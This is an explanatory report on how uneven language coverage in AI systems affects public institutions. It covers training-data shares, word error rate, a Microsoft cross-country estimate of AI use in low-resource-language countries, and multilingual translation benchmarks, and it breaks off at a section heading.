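# How uneven language coverage affects where institutions use AI

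## Why AI works better in some languages, and what an institution can do about it

Software that writes, translates or transcribes language works much better in English than in most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. A hospital, court or benefits office cannot ignore this gap the way a person drafting a birthday message can, because it has to serve people in whatever language they speak. Language coverage means how well an AI system works in a given language or dialect, whether or not the vendor lists that language as supported. Where coverage is poor, a public body can wait until the software improves before using it, or use it anyway and accept worse results. Researchers have studied the technical gap closely, but they know much less about which of these choices institutions make, and why.

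### How a model learns a language

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The model then goes through an enormous amount of this text, predicting each next token. After each prediction, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. The model gets no grammar or dictionary, so whatever it can do in Finnish or Fijian comes from patterns in text in that language, plus whatever carries over from others. In *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo says that models generally do well on tasks that resemble their training data and badly on tasks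 far from it. Koyejo adds that training on one language can improve a model's performance in a related one, as with Spanish and Portuguese.

Speech recognition, which turns speech into text, needs scarcer data, namely recordings paired with accurate transcripts. Many current systems first learn a general representation of speech sounds from raw audio without transcripts, then train on paired recordings to connect those sounds to written words. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, whose first stage used 3.84 million hours of unlabelled speech in 1,239 languages, along with further audio in unidentified languages. Raw audio is available on that scale, but paired recordings are the bottleneck, and they require an established way of writing the language, which many languages lack.

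### Web text, and why speakers do not predict it

Developers take much of their training text from the web, often by way of Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that anyone may download. Common Crawl names Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the training sets that developers have built from it. A language's share of the archive is therefore a fair proxy for how much of that language a model has met. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a benchmark of how well models command 30 languages, give the shares in a crawl from March 2026 alongside the number of speakers. A selection:

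| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of archived pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

In a million archived pages, about 410,000 would be in English and one in Fijian. The figures for the least common languages are rough. Common Crawl counts each HTML page under its main language, using a detector that can identify only 160 languages, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Developers also filter the archive before training and add material from elsewhere. None of this comes close to closing a gap of five orders of magnitude, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

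The number of speakers, in the middle column, is a poor predictor of a language's share of pages, in the last. Icelandic and Fijian have almost the same number of speakers, yet Icelandic has several hundred times as many pages. Tagalog has some 80 million speakers and about a quarter of Icelandic's share. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet, where people who speak Tagalog at home read and write a great deal of English. Koyejo draws a similar contrast between Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but too little digitised material, and Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but a long record of documentation and digital preservation. The amount of text depends on who writes in the language, for what purposes, and whether anyone puts the writing online.

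A low-resource language is one with little digital text or recorded speech to train on, however many speakers it has. Quechua, with millions of speakers, qualifies. High-resource languages, such as English, French and Mandarin, have plenty of training data. However, *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 research papers, found no agreed definition of "low-resource". Some of the papers defined it by the amount of data, others by missing tools, scarce money, a shortage of trained researchers or a community's lack of say over what others build for it. Lack of data tends to persist. *Structural Silence* (2026) describes a feedback loop that English entered with a long lead: more web text leads to better models, which attract more users and investment, which fund further development.

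The tokenizer widens the gap a little more. It splits text into fragments, called tokens, that appear often in its training text, so common English words stay whole or split into sensible parts while words from smaller languages break into many pieces. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) show in *Versteasch du mi?* that one widely used tokenizer cuts the English word "tokenization" into two natural parts and its Irish equivalent, "ionchomharthú", into five that don't match the word's structure. More tokens per sentence cost more, since many providers charge by the token, and use up more of the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

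The shortage is worse for speech. For *WorldSpeech*, Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gathered paired recordings and transcripts, mainly from parliaments that publish verbatim records, and added some from broadcasters and public-domain audiobooks. They collected about 65,000 hours in 76 languages, but only 24 of those languages passed 1,000 hours. Many governments publish no transcripts or restrict access to their recordings. A harder obstacle is that matching hours of audio to the right lines of a transcript requires a speech recogniser that already copes with the language. In Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Sinhala, the researchers' first attempt could use only a fraction of the audio, even though the transcripts existed.

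If no recordings of a language exist, someone has to make them. Meta's contractors aimed for ten hours of speech from ten native speakers in each of 350 to 400 languages, but they could not always find ten people in time. Some fluent speakers were uncomfortable writing their language, so other people prepared the transcripts, sometimes by hand for a typist elsewhere to digitise.

### Dialects inside well-served languages

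A dialect is a variety of a language that belongs to a region or a social group. The survey *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* (2024) notes that the line between a dialect and a language is not sharp. For an institution, the label matters less than the fact that a language can have abundant data while the dialects many of its speakers use have hardly any.

German has the second-largest share of pages in the table above, but not all varieties of German are well covered. In South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province of northern Italy, about 300,000 people use local dialects in daily life. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, these dialects are largely absent from the text that language models learn from. Schools, newspapers and laws use standard German, so most German text on the web is standard, while people use dialect mainly in conversation and private messages.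 Developers also often deliberately leave non-standard text out of their training sets. The gap is hard to see in databases of language resources because they file their contents under international language codes, and a variety without its own code is grouped with the larger language. An office in Bolzano, the provincial capital, can learn rather little from a good score for "German" about how well the software will handle the German its callers speak.

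This difficulty is greater with speech, because people who write the standard language may still speak with a strong regional accent or in dialect. Parliamentary debates and audiobooks are formal speech. Asonitis and colleagues list Québécois French, Austrian German, Moroccan Arabic and six Latin American varieties of Spanish among those that had no dedicated training collection, although all are varieties of widely spoken languages.

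### Generating text, translating it, transcribing speech

Public bodies use language software for three jobs, and a language may be well covered for one but poorly covered for another. Text generation includes drafting letters, answering questions and summarising files. Machine translation uses either a dedicated system or a general language model. Speech recognition transcribes calls, hearings and consultations. A language may, for example, have many books and news sites but almost no transcribed speech.

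Text generation, translation and speech recognition also go wrong in different ways. Burkert and colleagues distinguish fluency, the ability to produce text that looks right, from the ability to judge whether a text is right and to keep its meaning in translation. Generated text in a weakly covered language can be fluent but wrong, and people are less likely to check text that reads smoothly. With translation, the official who sends a letter usually cannot read the version the recipient gets. This is the reason for human review, in which a qualified speaker checks and corrects the output before anyone uses it. Speech recognition errors tend to affect particular speakers, so a service can seem accurate on average and still repeatedly fail the same callers.

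Institutions increasingly chain these functions. Medical documentation software, for example, transcribes a consultation and then passes the transcript to a language model, which drafts the clinical note. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small error in the transcript can then become a serious one in a well-formatted note that looks correct.

### Word error rate and its limits

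The standard measure for speech recognition is word error rate. An evaluator compares the transcript with what the speaker said and counts the words that the software got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken, N:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a clerk says the ten-word sentence "Please bring your passport and two recent photographs on Monday", and the software transcribes it as "Please bring your passport and two recent photograph Monday". The transcript has one substitution ("photograph" for "photographs") and one deletion ("on"). Two errors over ten words give a word error rate of 20%. Added words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100% when the software inserts words nobody said.

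Vendors can set a low bar for listing a language as supported. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide listed 57 of the 98 languages in its model's training data. The threshold was a word error rate under 50%, so a listed language could have nearly half its words transcribed wrong. By November 2026, OpenAI described the same model, Whisper, as supporting all 98 languages with accuracy that varies by language, but the new wording did not improve transcription of the other 41.

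A low error rate can mislead too, because the formula gives every word the same weight. A patient might say, "Well, um, I have had no pain in my chest since Tuesday, and I have been sleeping, you know, fine." If a transcript of this twenty-word sentence drops "well", "um", "and", "you" and "know", its error rate is 25%, but it keeps everything the doctor needs. A transcript that drops only "no" has an error rate of 5%, but it records chest pain since Tuesday that the patient did not have.

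Clinical researchers have collected real and constructed cases of this kind. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". Jiang and colleagues describe a patient who can climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless, which becomes three or four steps in the transcript. In another of their examples, two hours of intense pain become two days.

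Error rates are also hard to compare between languages. In Kurdish, a single word can express what takes a sentence in English, so one wrong ending affects a larger unit of meaning. For Mandarin and Cantonese, Asonitis and colleagues count characters instead of words. Where a language has no settled spelling, an evaluator may mark a correct transcript as wrong because its spelling differs from the reference. A 20% error rate in one language is therefore not equivalent to 20% in another, and an institution that wants to know whether a system is safe needs to see which words it gets wrong, and for which speakers.

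### Four ways to respond

Delayed adoption means an institution holds back a system because it works badly in a language the institution must serve. Lower-quality deployment means the institution uses the system in that language anyway. Under selective deployment, it uses AI only in the well-covered languages and serves speakers of other languages by older means, such as human interpreters, or does not serve them at all. The remaining option is to pay for better coverage.

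In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) examine the ethics of a parallel problem, medical algorithms that perform worse for groups with little data. They argue that delaying such a tool withholds a benefit from patients it could already help, while releasing it to everyone exposes the poorly represented group to harm. They defend selective release for a breast cancer tool that Cambridge researchers built on the records of almost a million women and offered only to women. Men, who account for about one case in a hundred, were no worse off, and unreliable predictions could have hurt them. In return, developers should tell excluded patients about the gap, provide them with other services and urgently collect the missing data. Vandersluis and Savulescu also accept releasing a tool to everyone when it performs worse for one group, if it still does that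 group more good than harm and people receive accurate figures for their own group.

Much of this applies to language, but not all of it. Male breast cancer is rare for biological reasons, whereas a language is short of data largely because governments, schools and publishers have not used it much. *Generalization*, a 2024 article on clinical AI, warns that selective deployment along social and cultural lines can repeat earlier exclusion. The shortage is also easier to remedy. Cases of a rare disease may take years to accumulate, but millions of people could record Swahili tomorrow if someone paid them. The "no worse off" argument also depends on the older service surviving. *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, Feldblyum Le Blevennec's 2025 reply to Vandersluis and Savulescu, raises the problem of declining human expertise. In language services, an interpreting department might shrink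 once software handles its busiest languages, and then have nobody left for the others.

An institution can pay for better coverage by commissioning recordings or texts and using them to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. This is easiest with an open-weight model, which the institution can download and run on its own computers. Governments can fund a model for one language or a family of related languages. Machine-translated training text is cheap, but Koyejo reports that in Vietnamese it often produced phrasing that made sense word by word but was culturally wrong. Data from the speakers themselves is better, but it raises questions of ownership, since outsiders have a long record of collecting material from communities and giving nothing back. Some communities now license their data on their own terms.

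### What would count as evidence

The four responses can look alike from outside. Low use of AI in a country whose main languages have little data might mean that institutions are delaying adoption, or it might reflect poverty, poor internet access or a lack of trained staff. The most useful comparison is between languages within the same institution. If a ministry launches a service in French but postpones it in another official language, the delay is probably a response to weak language coverage, particularly if the ministry records accuracy as the reason. Privacy law, procurement rules or cost alone can also delay a project.

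Showing that an institution uses a lower-quality system in some language requires evidence that the system is in use in that language and a measurement showing that it works worse there, preferably on the institution's own calls or documents. It also matters whether the institution knew about the lower quality. Some institutions test each language before launch and go ahead because they think a flawed service is better than none, while others never test. Human review matters too, since a competent translator who corrects a rough machine draft may leave the public with a good text. If an institution deploys AI only in some languages, this should be evident from the list of languages it offers and from what happens to people whose language is missing. Spending on coverage leaves a record in contracts, budgets and published datasets.

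The record probably understates how often institutions delay adopting AI, because they announce the systems they launch but seldom publish a decision not to buy one. Staff may also use a free chatbot or translation app on their own phones while the official policy is still to wait. In that case, the people they serve are already getting the lower-quality service.

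## The cross-country estimate: AI use where low-resource languages dominate

In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of poor language coverage on a country's AI use from the effect of poverty, since the two often occur together. All five work at Microsoft's AI for Good research lab, and they describe the paper as the first country-level assessment of its kind. They reasoned that chatbots are less useful to people whose language they handle badly, so fewer people should use them where such languages dominate. Use was lower in those countries, but most of the difference disappears after adjusting for income and infrastructure, and what remains depends on far fewer countries than the 147 in the sample.

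### Counting AI users from Microsoft's records

The study measures AI use with Microsoft's AI User Share, an estimate of the percentage of a country's working-age people (aged 15 to 64) who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's analysts calculate it from the company's anonymised usage records, not a survey, and adjust for the market share of different operating systems and devices, internet access and population. In a later report in the same series, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft calls it the strongest cross-country measure available but acknowledges that no single metric is perfect.

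The adjustment probably matters most where few people own a Windows computer and most go online by phone, as in many of the poorer countries the study is about. The statistic also doesn't distinguish between the languages people use. A student in Malawi who asks a chatbot questions counts as an AI user whether she writes in English or Chichewa.

### One language per country

To label countries, Misra and colleagues first sorted languages into three groups using FineWeb2, a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. The high-resource group includes English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Mandarin and Japanese. The middle group, with a moderate amount of text, includes Arabic, Hindi, Polish, Thai, Korean and Vietnamese. All other languages, such as Chichewa, Inuktitut and Guarani, are low-resource.

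They then needed one language for each country. The CIA World Factbook describes every country's official and widely spoken languages in free text, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 pick out the dominant one. If that language is in the high or middle group, the country gets the same label. Any other country counts as low-resource by default. Under this rule, Switzerland, with four national languages, and Nigeria, with several hundred languages, are both high-resource countries. For the main analysis, the researchers merged the high and middle groups and compared the low-resource-language countries with the rest.

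### From 11.4 points to 2.1

In 2025 the average share of AI users was 9.9% in the low-resource-language countries and 21.3% in the others, a difference of 11.4 percentage points. A year earlier the shares were 8.5% and 17.2%. These raw averages compare countries like Malawi with countries like Norway, which differ in much more than language.

Misra and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to countries without a low-resource dominant language when they otherwise resemble the countries that have one. For each country, they estimate the probability p of having a low-resource dominant language, given its income per head, electricity access, internet access and age structure. Each low-resource-language country counts once, and each of the others counts p / (1 − p) times. A rich, well-connected country with p = 0.02 therefore counts about 0.02 times, while one with p = 0.5 counts once.

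On the weighted data they fit a fractional logit model, a kind of regression for outcomes that have to lie between 0 and 100%:

log(s / (1 − s)) = a + τL + b·X

Here s is the expected share of AI users, L is 1 for low-resource-language countries and 0 for others, X stands for the same four characteristics, and τ is the effect of the language label. Setting L to 0 for the low-resource-language countries gives the share the model predicts they would have if their dominant language were better resourced. That share is 12.1%, compared with an observed 10.0% in this part of the analysis, so the adjusted gap is 2.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 3.76).

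Controlling for income, electricity, internet access and age removes more than four-fifths of the raw difference in AI use. These factors explain that part of the difference, or at least the model cannot separate their effects from that of language. In a country with 10 million working-age people and a million AI users, closing the remaining gap would add about 210,000 users.

### How firm the estimate is

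The researchers also ran three other estimators on the same data with the same controls. An ordinary regression counts every country equally. A second method uses the weights without an outcome model. The third, the "doubly robust" method, uses both, and its estimate is sound if either the weights or the outcome model is right.

| Method | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted fractional logit (main estimate) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
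| Weights alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |
| Doubly robust | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |

Two of the four intervals just include zero, so by the usual standard those methods cannot quite rule out a gap of zero. The difference between lower bounds of −0.09 and 0.38 is too small to support much of an argument either way. The width of all four intervals matters more. The true gap could be a few tenths of a point, which would hardly matter for policy, or nearly 4 points, which would be more than a third of current use in these countries. The four estimates are close together, but this is only mildly reassuring because they share the same country labels, controls and usage data.

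The intervals are wide because few countries make a useful comparison. After weighting, the comparison group in the Microsoft study has an effective sample size of 21.1, meaning it carries about as much information as 21 equally weighted countries. This is calculated with Leslie Kish's formula, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each country. For example, if ten countries had a weight of 1 and ninety had a weight of 0.02, the effective sample size would be about 14. Most of the weight in the study goes to countries that resemble the low-resource-language countries in income and infrastructure but have a dominant language with more text. A few wrong labels among these countries could change the result.

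The evidence on change over time is weaker still. The estimated gap was 1.2 points in 2024 and 2.1 in 2025. Misra and colleagues compared growth in the two groups using a difference-in-differences analysis and found a change of 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. They conclude that low-resource-language countries are not catching up. But the two measurements are only a year apart and the interval is wider than the gap itself, so the gap could have shrunk or grown substantially without the study detecting it.

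### What "20% lower" means

Observed AI use is 10.0%, which is 17% below the predicted 12.1%. The same calculation for the interval gives a shortfall of between 4% and 27%. Misra and colleagues instead report a share of AI users about 20% lower "relative to their baseline". Their baseline is the observed 10.0%, and dividing the 2.1-point gap by it gives 21%, which is how much AI use would rise if the gap closed.

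*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) reports that adoption in countries where low-resource languages dominate is 20% lower than predicted. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi and Laos as countries where language lowers adoption. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) relays Microsoft's findings in a trade magazine. All three rest on Microsoft's own usage data, though someone who sees the claim in several places may take it for several findings.

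### Why Chad counts as high-resource

Angola, Chad and the Democratic Republic of Congo are all classified as high-resource. Portuguese is an official language of Angola, and French is one in Chad and DR Congo, but many people in these countries mainly speak languages such as Kimbundu, Sara or Lingala, for which there is little text. Paraguay is also classified as high-resource, although most Paraguayans speak Guarani, which Misra and colleagues themselves give as an example of a low-resource language.

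If poor language coverage does reduce AI use, labels like these should make the estimated gap too small, because they put countries with poor coverage into the comparison group and lower its average. Poor countries with a European official language are also likely to resemble the low-resource group in income and infrastructure, which gives them a large weight. Suppose that mislabelled countries where 10% of people use AI made up a fifth of the comparison group's weight. For the whole group to average 12.1%, the correctly labelled countries would have to average 12.6%, and the real gap would be 2.6 points.

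Errors in the other direction have the same effect. The Philippines and South Africa count as low-resource, yet many people in both can use a chatbot in English. Including these countries probably raises the low-resource group's average. Misra and colleagues say their estimate looks conservative, and that other rules for classifying countries gave similar or larger gaps.

The direction of the bias would be clear if the labelling errors were random, but they may not be. Angola is labelled high-resource and Mozambique low-resource, although Portuguese is an official language in both. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire also have different labels, although French has long been the language of government in both. The label may partly reflect how far a European language has spread through the population, which depends on schooling and on how many people live in cities. Both would raise AI use by themselves,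 and neither is among the four controls. Misra and colleagues note in their introduction that better-educated countries adopt AI earlier, and in their limitations that low literacy can keep people from using it, but their model includes neither education nor literacy. It also omits digital skills. Microsoft's 2026 report puts basic digital skills at 70.1% in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South. If low-resource-language countries have less schooling than their income would suggest, the regression attributes some of the effect of schooling to language and overestimates the gap.

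The labels probably make the gap look smaller than it is, while the missing controls may make it look larger, and the published results don't show which effect is stronger. The regression also has no measure of how well any model works in each country's languages. Models do worse in languages with little text, and the researchers find that fewer people use AI in countries where such languages dominate. They infer that the first causes the second, which is plausible but untested. A 2-point gap with this much uncertainty doesn't support their conclusion that building better datasets is "the only solution".

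### Microsoft's figures since then

Microsoft still updates AI User Share, but its 2026 reports break it down by Global North and South and do not repeat the language estimate. The second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release.

| Period | North (%) | South (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
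| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. The gap has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has hardly moved because use has grown by about a quarter in both. Neither measure isolates the effect of language, since the South usually includes most of Latin America, where Spanish and Portuguese dominate. Microsoft first attributes the divide to electricity, internet connections and digital skills, and mentions access in local languages only in its conclusion.

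Microsoft gives language a larger role in explaining growth in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 economies where AI use has grown fastest since mid-2025. The share of AI users rose by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan, and Microsoft says that better performance in local languages appears to be one of the main causes. In South Korea, use rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. This timing is better evidence that language matters than a comparison between countries, because a country's income and schooling change little in six months. But new models also improved in other ways, new image features drew people in, and Japan's national AI policies took effect in the same period. Korean, Thai and Japanese are also not low-resource languages in the classification that Misra and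 colleagues use.

AI use also grew quickly in some countries where low-resource languages dominate. The share of AI users rose by 32% in Mongolia, 31% in Laos and about 25% in Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan and Cambodia, compared with 18% worldwide. Microsoft had singled out Laos a few months earlier as a country held back by language. Improvements in how models handle smaller languages could explain this growth, but cheaper phones or a low starting point could explain it just as well. The test Microsoft cites as evidence of better multilingual performance covers 14 languages, and Mongolian, Lao, Kyrgyz, Uzbek and Khmer are not among them.

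### Switching to English

People whose language a chatbot handles badly may write to it in another language, and Daepp, of Microsoft Research, and Slaughter, of the University of Washington, found signs that many did. They studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. To compare countries, they sampled up to 250 users from each and up to 20 conversations per user, which gives a small country as much influence as India. They left out anyone with fewer than five conversations to focus on people who had come back to the tool. Software identified the language of each conversation, and the researchers compared the share of users who mostly wrote in English with estimates of how many people in each country know English.

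In Europe and the Americas, the share of people who know English was generally larger than the share of users who mostly wrote in it. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the reverse was true. Across languages, use stayed below 1% of the English level until a language reached a middling score on a standard test of model performance, then rose with the score. African languages, which had the lowest scores, were almost absent from the conversations.

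People who know English and have a poorly served first language would behave this way, but so would students who are taught in English. Schoolwork was the most common use in most countries and made up a larger share of use in poorer ones. Secondary schools and universities in much of Africa and South Asia teach in English, so a student there may paste in an assignment in English however good the chatbot is in Yoruba or Bengali. Early users are also likely to know more English than the average person in their country. That should be true in Europe too, yet users there wrote in English less than they could have. But European pupils mostly do their schoolwork in the national language, so comparing the continents cannot show whether the difference comes from poor language support or from schooling in English. Daepp and Slaughter call their study descriptive, make no causal claims, and point out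 that models have improved in many languages since 2024.

The switch to English also changes how to read the 2.1 points. AI User Share includes people who use AI only because they know a second language, so the number who could use it well in their own language is presumably lower than the statistic suggests. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation in Washington, has suggested that AI companies could show this directly by publishing the proportion of requests in each language for every country, which could then be compared with the population's first languages. For example, it says that if 95% of the requests to Anthropic's Claude from India were in English, AI would be spreading in a very different way than if 40% were in local languages.

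Microsoft collected the data for both studies, employed all the researchers except Slaughter, and sells AI products in the countries concerned. It publishes the country-level shares, so anyone could rerun the regression with different language labels, but outsiders cannot check how the company turns its usage records into those shares. Nor can anyone re-examine the Copilot conversations, because the researchers deleted them after the analysis to protect privacy.

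### From individual users to institutions

Even a precise estimate of this kind would be weak evidence of how a ministry or hospital uses AI. AI User Share counts people, and much of their use is personal. In the Copilot data, schoolwork and leisure made up a large part of use. A country can have many students using chatbots and no AI in its benefits offices. Conversely, a health ministry might run an automated advice line in a local language for callers with basic phones, who would probably not appear in Microsoft's records. The Center for Global Development notes that health and education apps from governments or charities may have a substantial number of users.

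A chatbot user can also switch to English, but an institution has to serve people in the languages they speak. A gap of 2.1 points in individual use is compatible with institutions adopting AI later, deploying it less well or deploying it selectively. The gap might even be a misleading guide to institutional use, since the officials who choose software often work in English or French and may find that a chatbot works well for them, however well it works for the people who write to them.

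The cross-country sources offer only indirect evidence on organisations. Microsoft cites McKinsey research that found AI adoption in Southeast Asia is growing faster than the global average and a significant share of organisations there have moved from pilots to large-scale use. Many of the region's languages have little data, so poor coverage has evidently not stopped organisations there from adopting AI, but Microsoft's account of the finding does not specify which languages their systems work in. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as the constraints on adoption across regions. It does not list language, unless one counts it under data. The Bank does mention language in its advice that developing countries should adapt small, affordable systems for specific tasks to local languages and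 needs. It also advises governments to use AI in public services.

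## What multilingual benchmarks show in 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks are a more direct measure of how well a model handles a language than the number of people who use AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Researchers run the same benchmark on many models to compare them.

MMLU-ProX, a benchmark from March 2025, contains the same 11,829 exam-style questions in each of 29 languages. The best model in its original tests, now far out of date, answered 70.3% correctly in English and 40.1% in Swahili. Since the questions are identical, the 30-point gap must come from the language or from flaws in the translated questions.

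Exam questions are less useful for comparing how well two models know Swahili, because a model that knows more physics will score higher in any language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sorted by cause the mistakes that one model, Alibaba's Qwen3, made on two multilingual tests in 11 languages. On translated competition maths, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a reasoning failure, in which the model understood the question but could not solve it. On a general-knowledge test, over 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge. Models also nearly always did their intermediate reasoning in English, whatever language the question was in.

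### Translating a sentence out and back

Translations into Kinyarwanda are hard to grade automatically because the grader would have to be at least as good at Kinyarwanda as the model being tested. Round-trip translation avoids this problem by having the model translate an English text into Kinyarwanda and back, so the grader only has to compare two English texts.

M-GATE, published in August 2026, uses this method for 29 languages and adds a grammar test for those 29 and English. Burkert and colleagues divide the 30 languages into three tiers of ten. The top tier includes German, Arabic and Korean, for which every major AI developer does dedicated training. Languages in the middle tier, such as Czech, Tamil and Icelandic, have strong institutional support and a reasonable amount of web text but do not get the same dedicated training. The bottom tier includes Tagalog, Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya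 and Fijian. They tested 53 models released by 13 developers between May 2024 and June 2026, running some several times with different reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering.

Each model gets the same 100 English sentences for every language. It translates each one into that language, then translates the result back into English in a separate request that doesn't include the original. The test sentences are private, but the researchers published a similar one, which describes fourteen claimants who each receive one-fortieth of a settlement, with the remainder going to the estate. To get full marks, the returned English would have to preserve the number of claimants, the size of each share and who gets the rest.

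Three small models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, score the result from 1 (key meaning largely gone) to 5 (fully preserved). The researchers average the three scores and rescale the average to run from 0 to 1, so a 3 becomes 0.5. The published comparisons mostly use the 50 hardest sentences, since strong models score close to the maximum on the rest.

To check the automatic judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of the round trips without seeing the judges' marks. The average human and automatic scores correlated at 0.78, and they agreed about as well for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones. This makes the scoring of the final English reasonably trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the translation out of English was good. A poor translation can come back as correct English if the model's errors in the two directions cancel, and the model can garble a good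 translation when turning it back into English.

### Data share and translation quality

Average translation scores correlate at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, which corresponds to about three-quarters of the variation between languages. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 0.001% to 0.01% counts as much as one from 0.1% to 1%. German scored 0.88 and French 0.87, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani scored between 0.29 and 0.31. The pattern also holds among Indo-European languages alone, so distance from English does not fully explain it.

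Maltese is the main exception, scoring 0.74 despite having about the same tiny share of the web as Kinyarwanda. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to carefully prepared parallel texts and sustained institutional investment, which Maltese has as an official language of the European Union. A government can therefore improve AI performance in its language beyond what the language's share of the web would suggest, though the study does not isolate the effect of EU translations.

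The scores are changing quickly at the bottom. This table converts them back to the judges' original scale:

| Languages and models | Score (0 to 1) | Judges' scale (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource, start of the period | 0.82 | 4.3 |
| High-resource, end of the period | 0.85 | 4.4 |
| Low-resource, start of the period | 0.33 | 2.3 |
| Low-resource, end of the period | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Low-resource, best recent models | about 0.74 | 4.0 |

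On the judges' scale, a 3 means the core of the message survived but something substantial, such as a quantity or an implication, changed or disappeared. A 4 means a minor loss of detail. The trend compares different models released at different times, and few date from before 2025, so the starting values are rough. High-resource languages also had little room to improve. Even so, the rise from 0.33 to 0.74 is large enough to justify a new test by any office that tried a chatbot in a low-resource language in 2024 and decided to wait.

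Very different kinds of performance can also produce the same average. A model whose every sentence scores 4 gets 0.75, as does a model that preserves three sentences in four perfectly and loses the meaning of the fourth. The second model would be far more dangerous in a benefits office.

Burkert and colleagues found that recent models handled numbers, dates and idioms well in the sentences they tested. The models' most consistent weakness was keeping track of who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might become "the concerns were dismissed". Most of the meaning is intact, but an official investigating a complaint needs to know who dismissed the concerns.

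All three researchers work for RWS, a translation company. Poor machine scores could help it sell human linguists' services, and good scores could help it sell AI translation. The gap is large but shrinking, so the published results do not obviously favour either side of the business. Keeping the test sentences private keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test. More reassuringly, researchers at the Tübingen AI Center independently found the same steep drop.

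### A harder test, with four languages in a row

Skorobogat and colleagues built that second benchmark, Lost in Translation (LiT), from 200 English texts, including academic abstracts and informal messages. Each text passes through a chain of four languages before returning to English, rather than going to one language and back. One African chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. The judge, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 points out of 100, so a single critical error fails it. In translation practice, a score below 80 calls for human review.

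Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, passed 97.0% of texts on the high-resource chains and 94.7% on the medium ones, but only 59.2% on the low-resource chains, where the next-best model passed 32.0%. Gemini's low-resource results ranged from 78.5% on the African chain to 40.0% on the South American one, which alternates Portuguese and Spanish with Quechua and Guarani.

Each text in LiT goes through five translations, but an office normally translates a letter once, so these rates understate how well its own translations would do. If every step were equally likely to ruin a text, a pass rate of 59.2% would mean that about 90% of texts pass any one step (0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59). This is only a rough guide, because the step from Spanish to Guarani is surely harder than the step from Portuguese. The final English also doesn't show which language caused a failure.

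Skorobogat and colleagues also compared benchmark scores with users' ratings of the models on LMArena, a chatbot comparison website. The ranking by round-trip scores almost exactly matched the users' ranking, with a correlation of 0.94, while scores on the translated maths test had almost no relation to the ratings. But the comparison covers only three models, each with and without reasoning, and seven languages with plenty of data, such as French and Japanese, so it shows little about whether round-trip scores would predict how Hausa speakers would rate the models.

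### Fluent text and hidden errors

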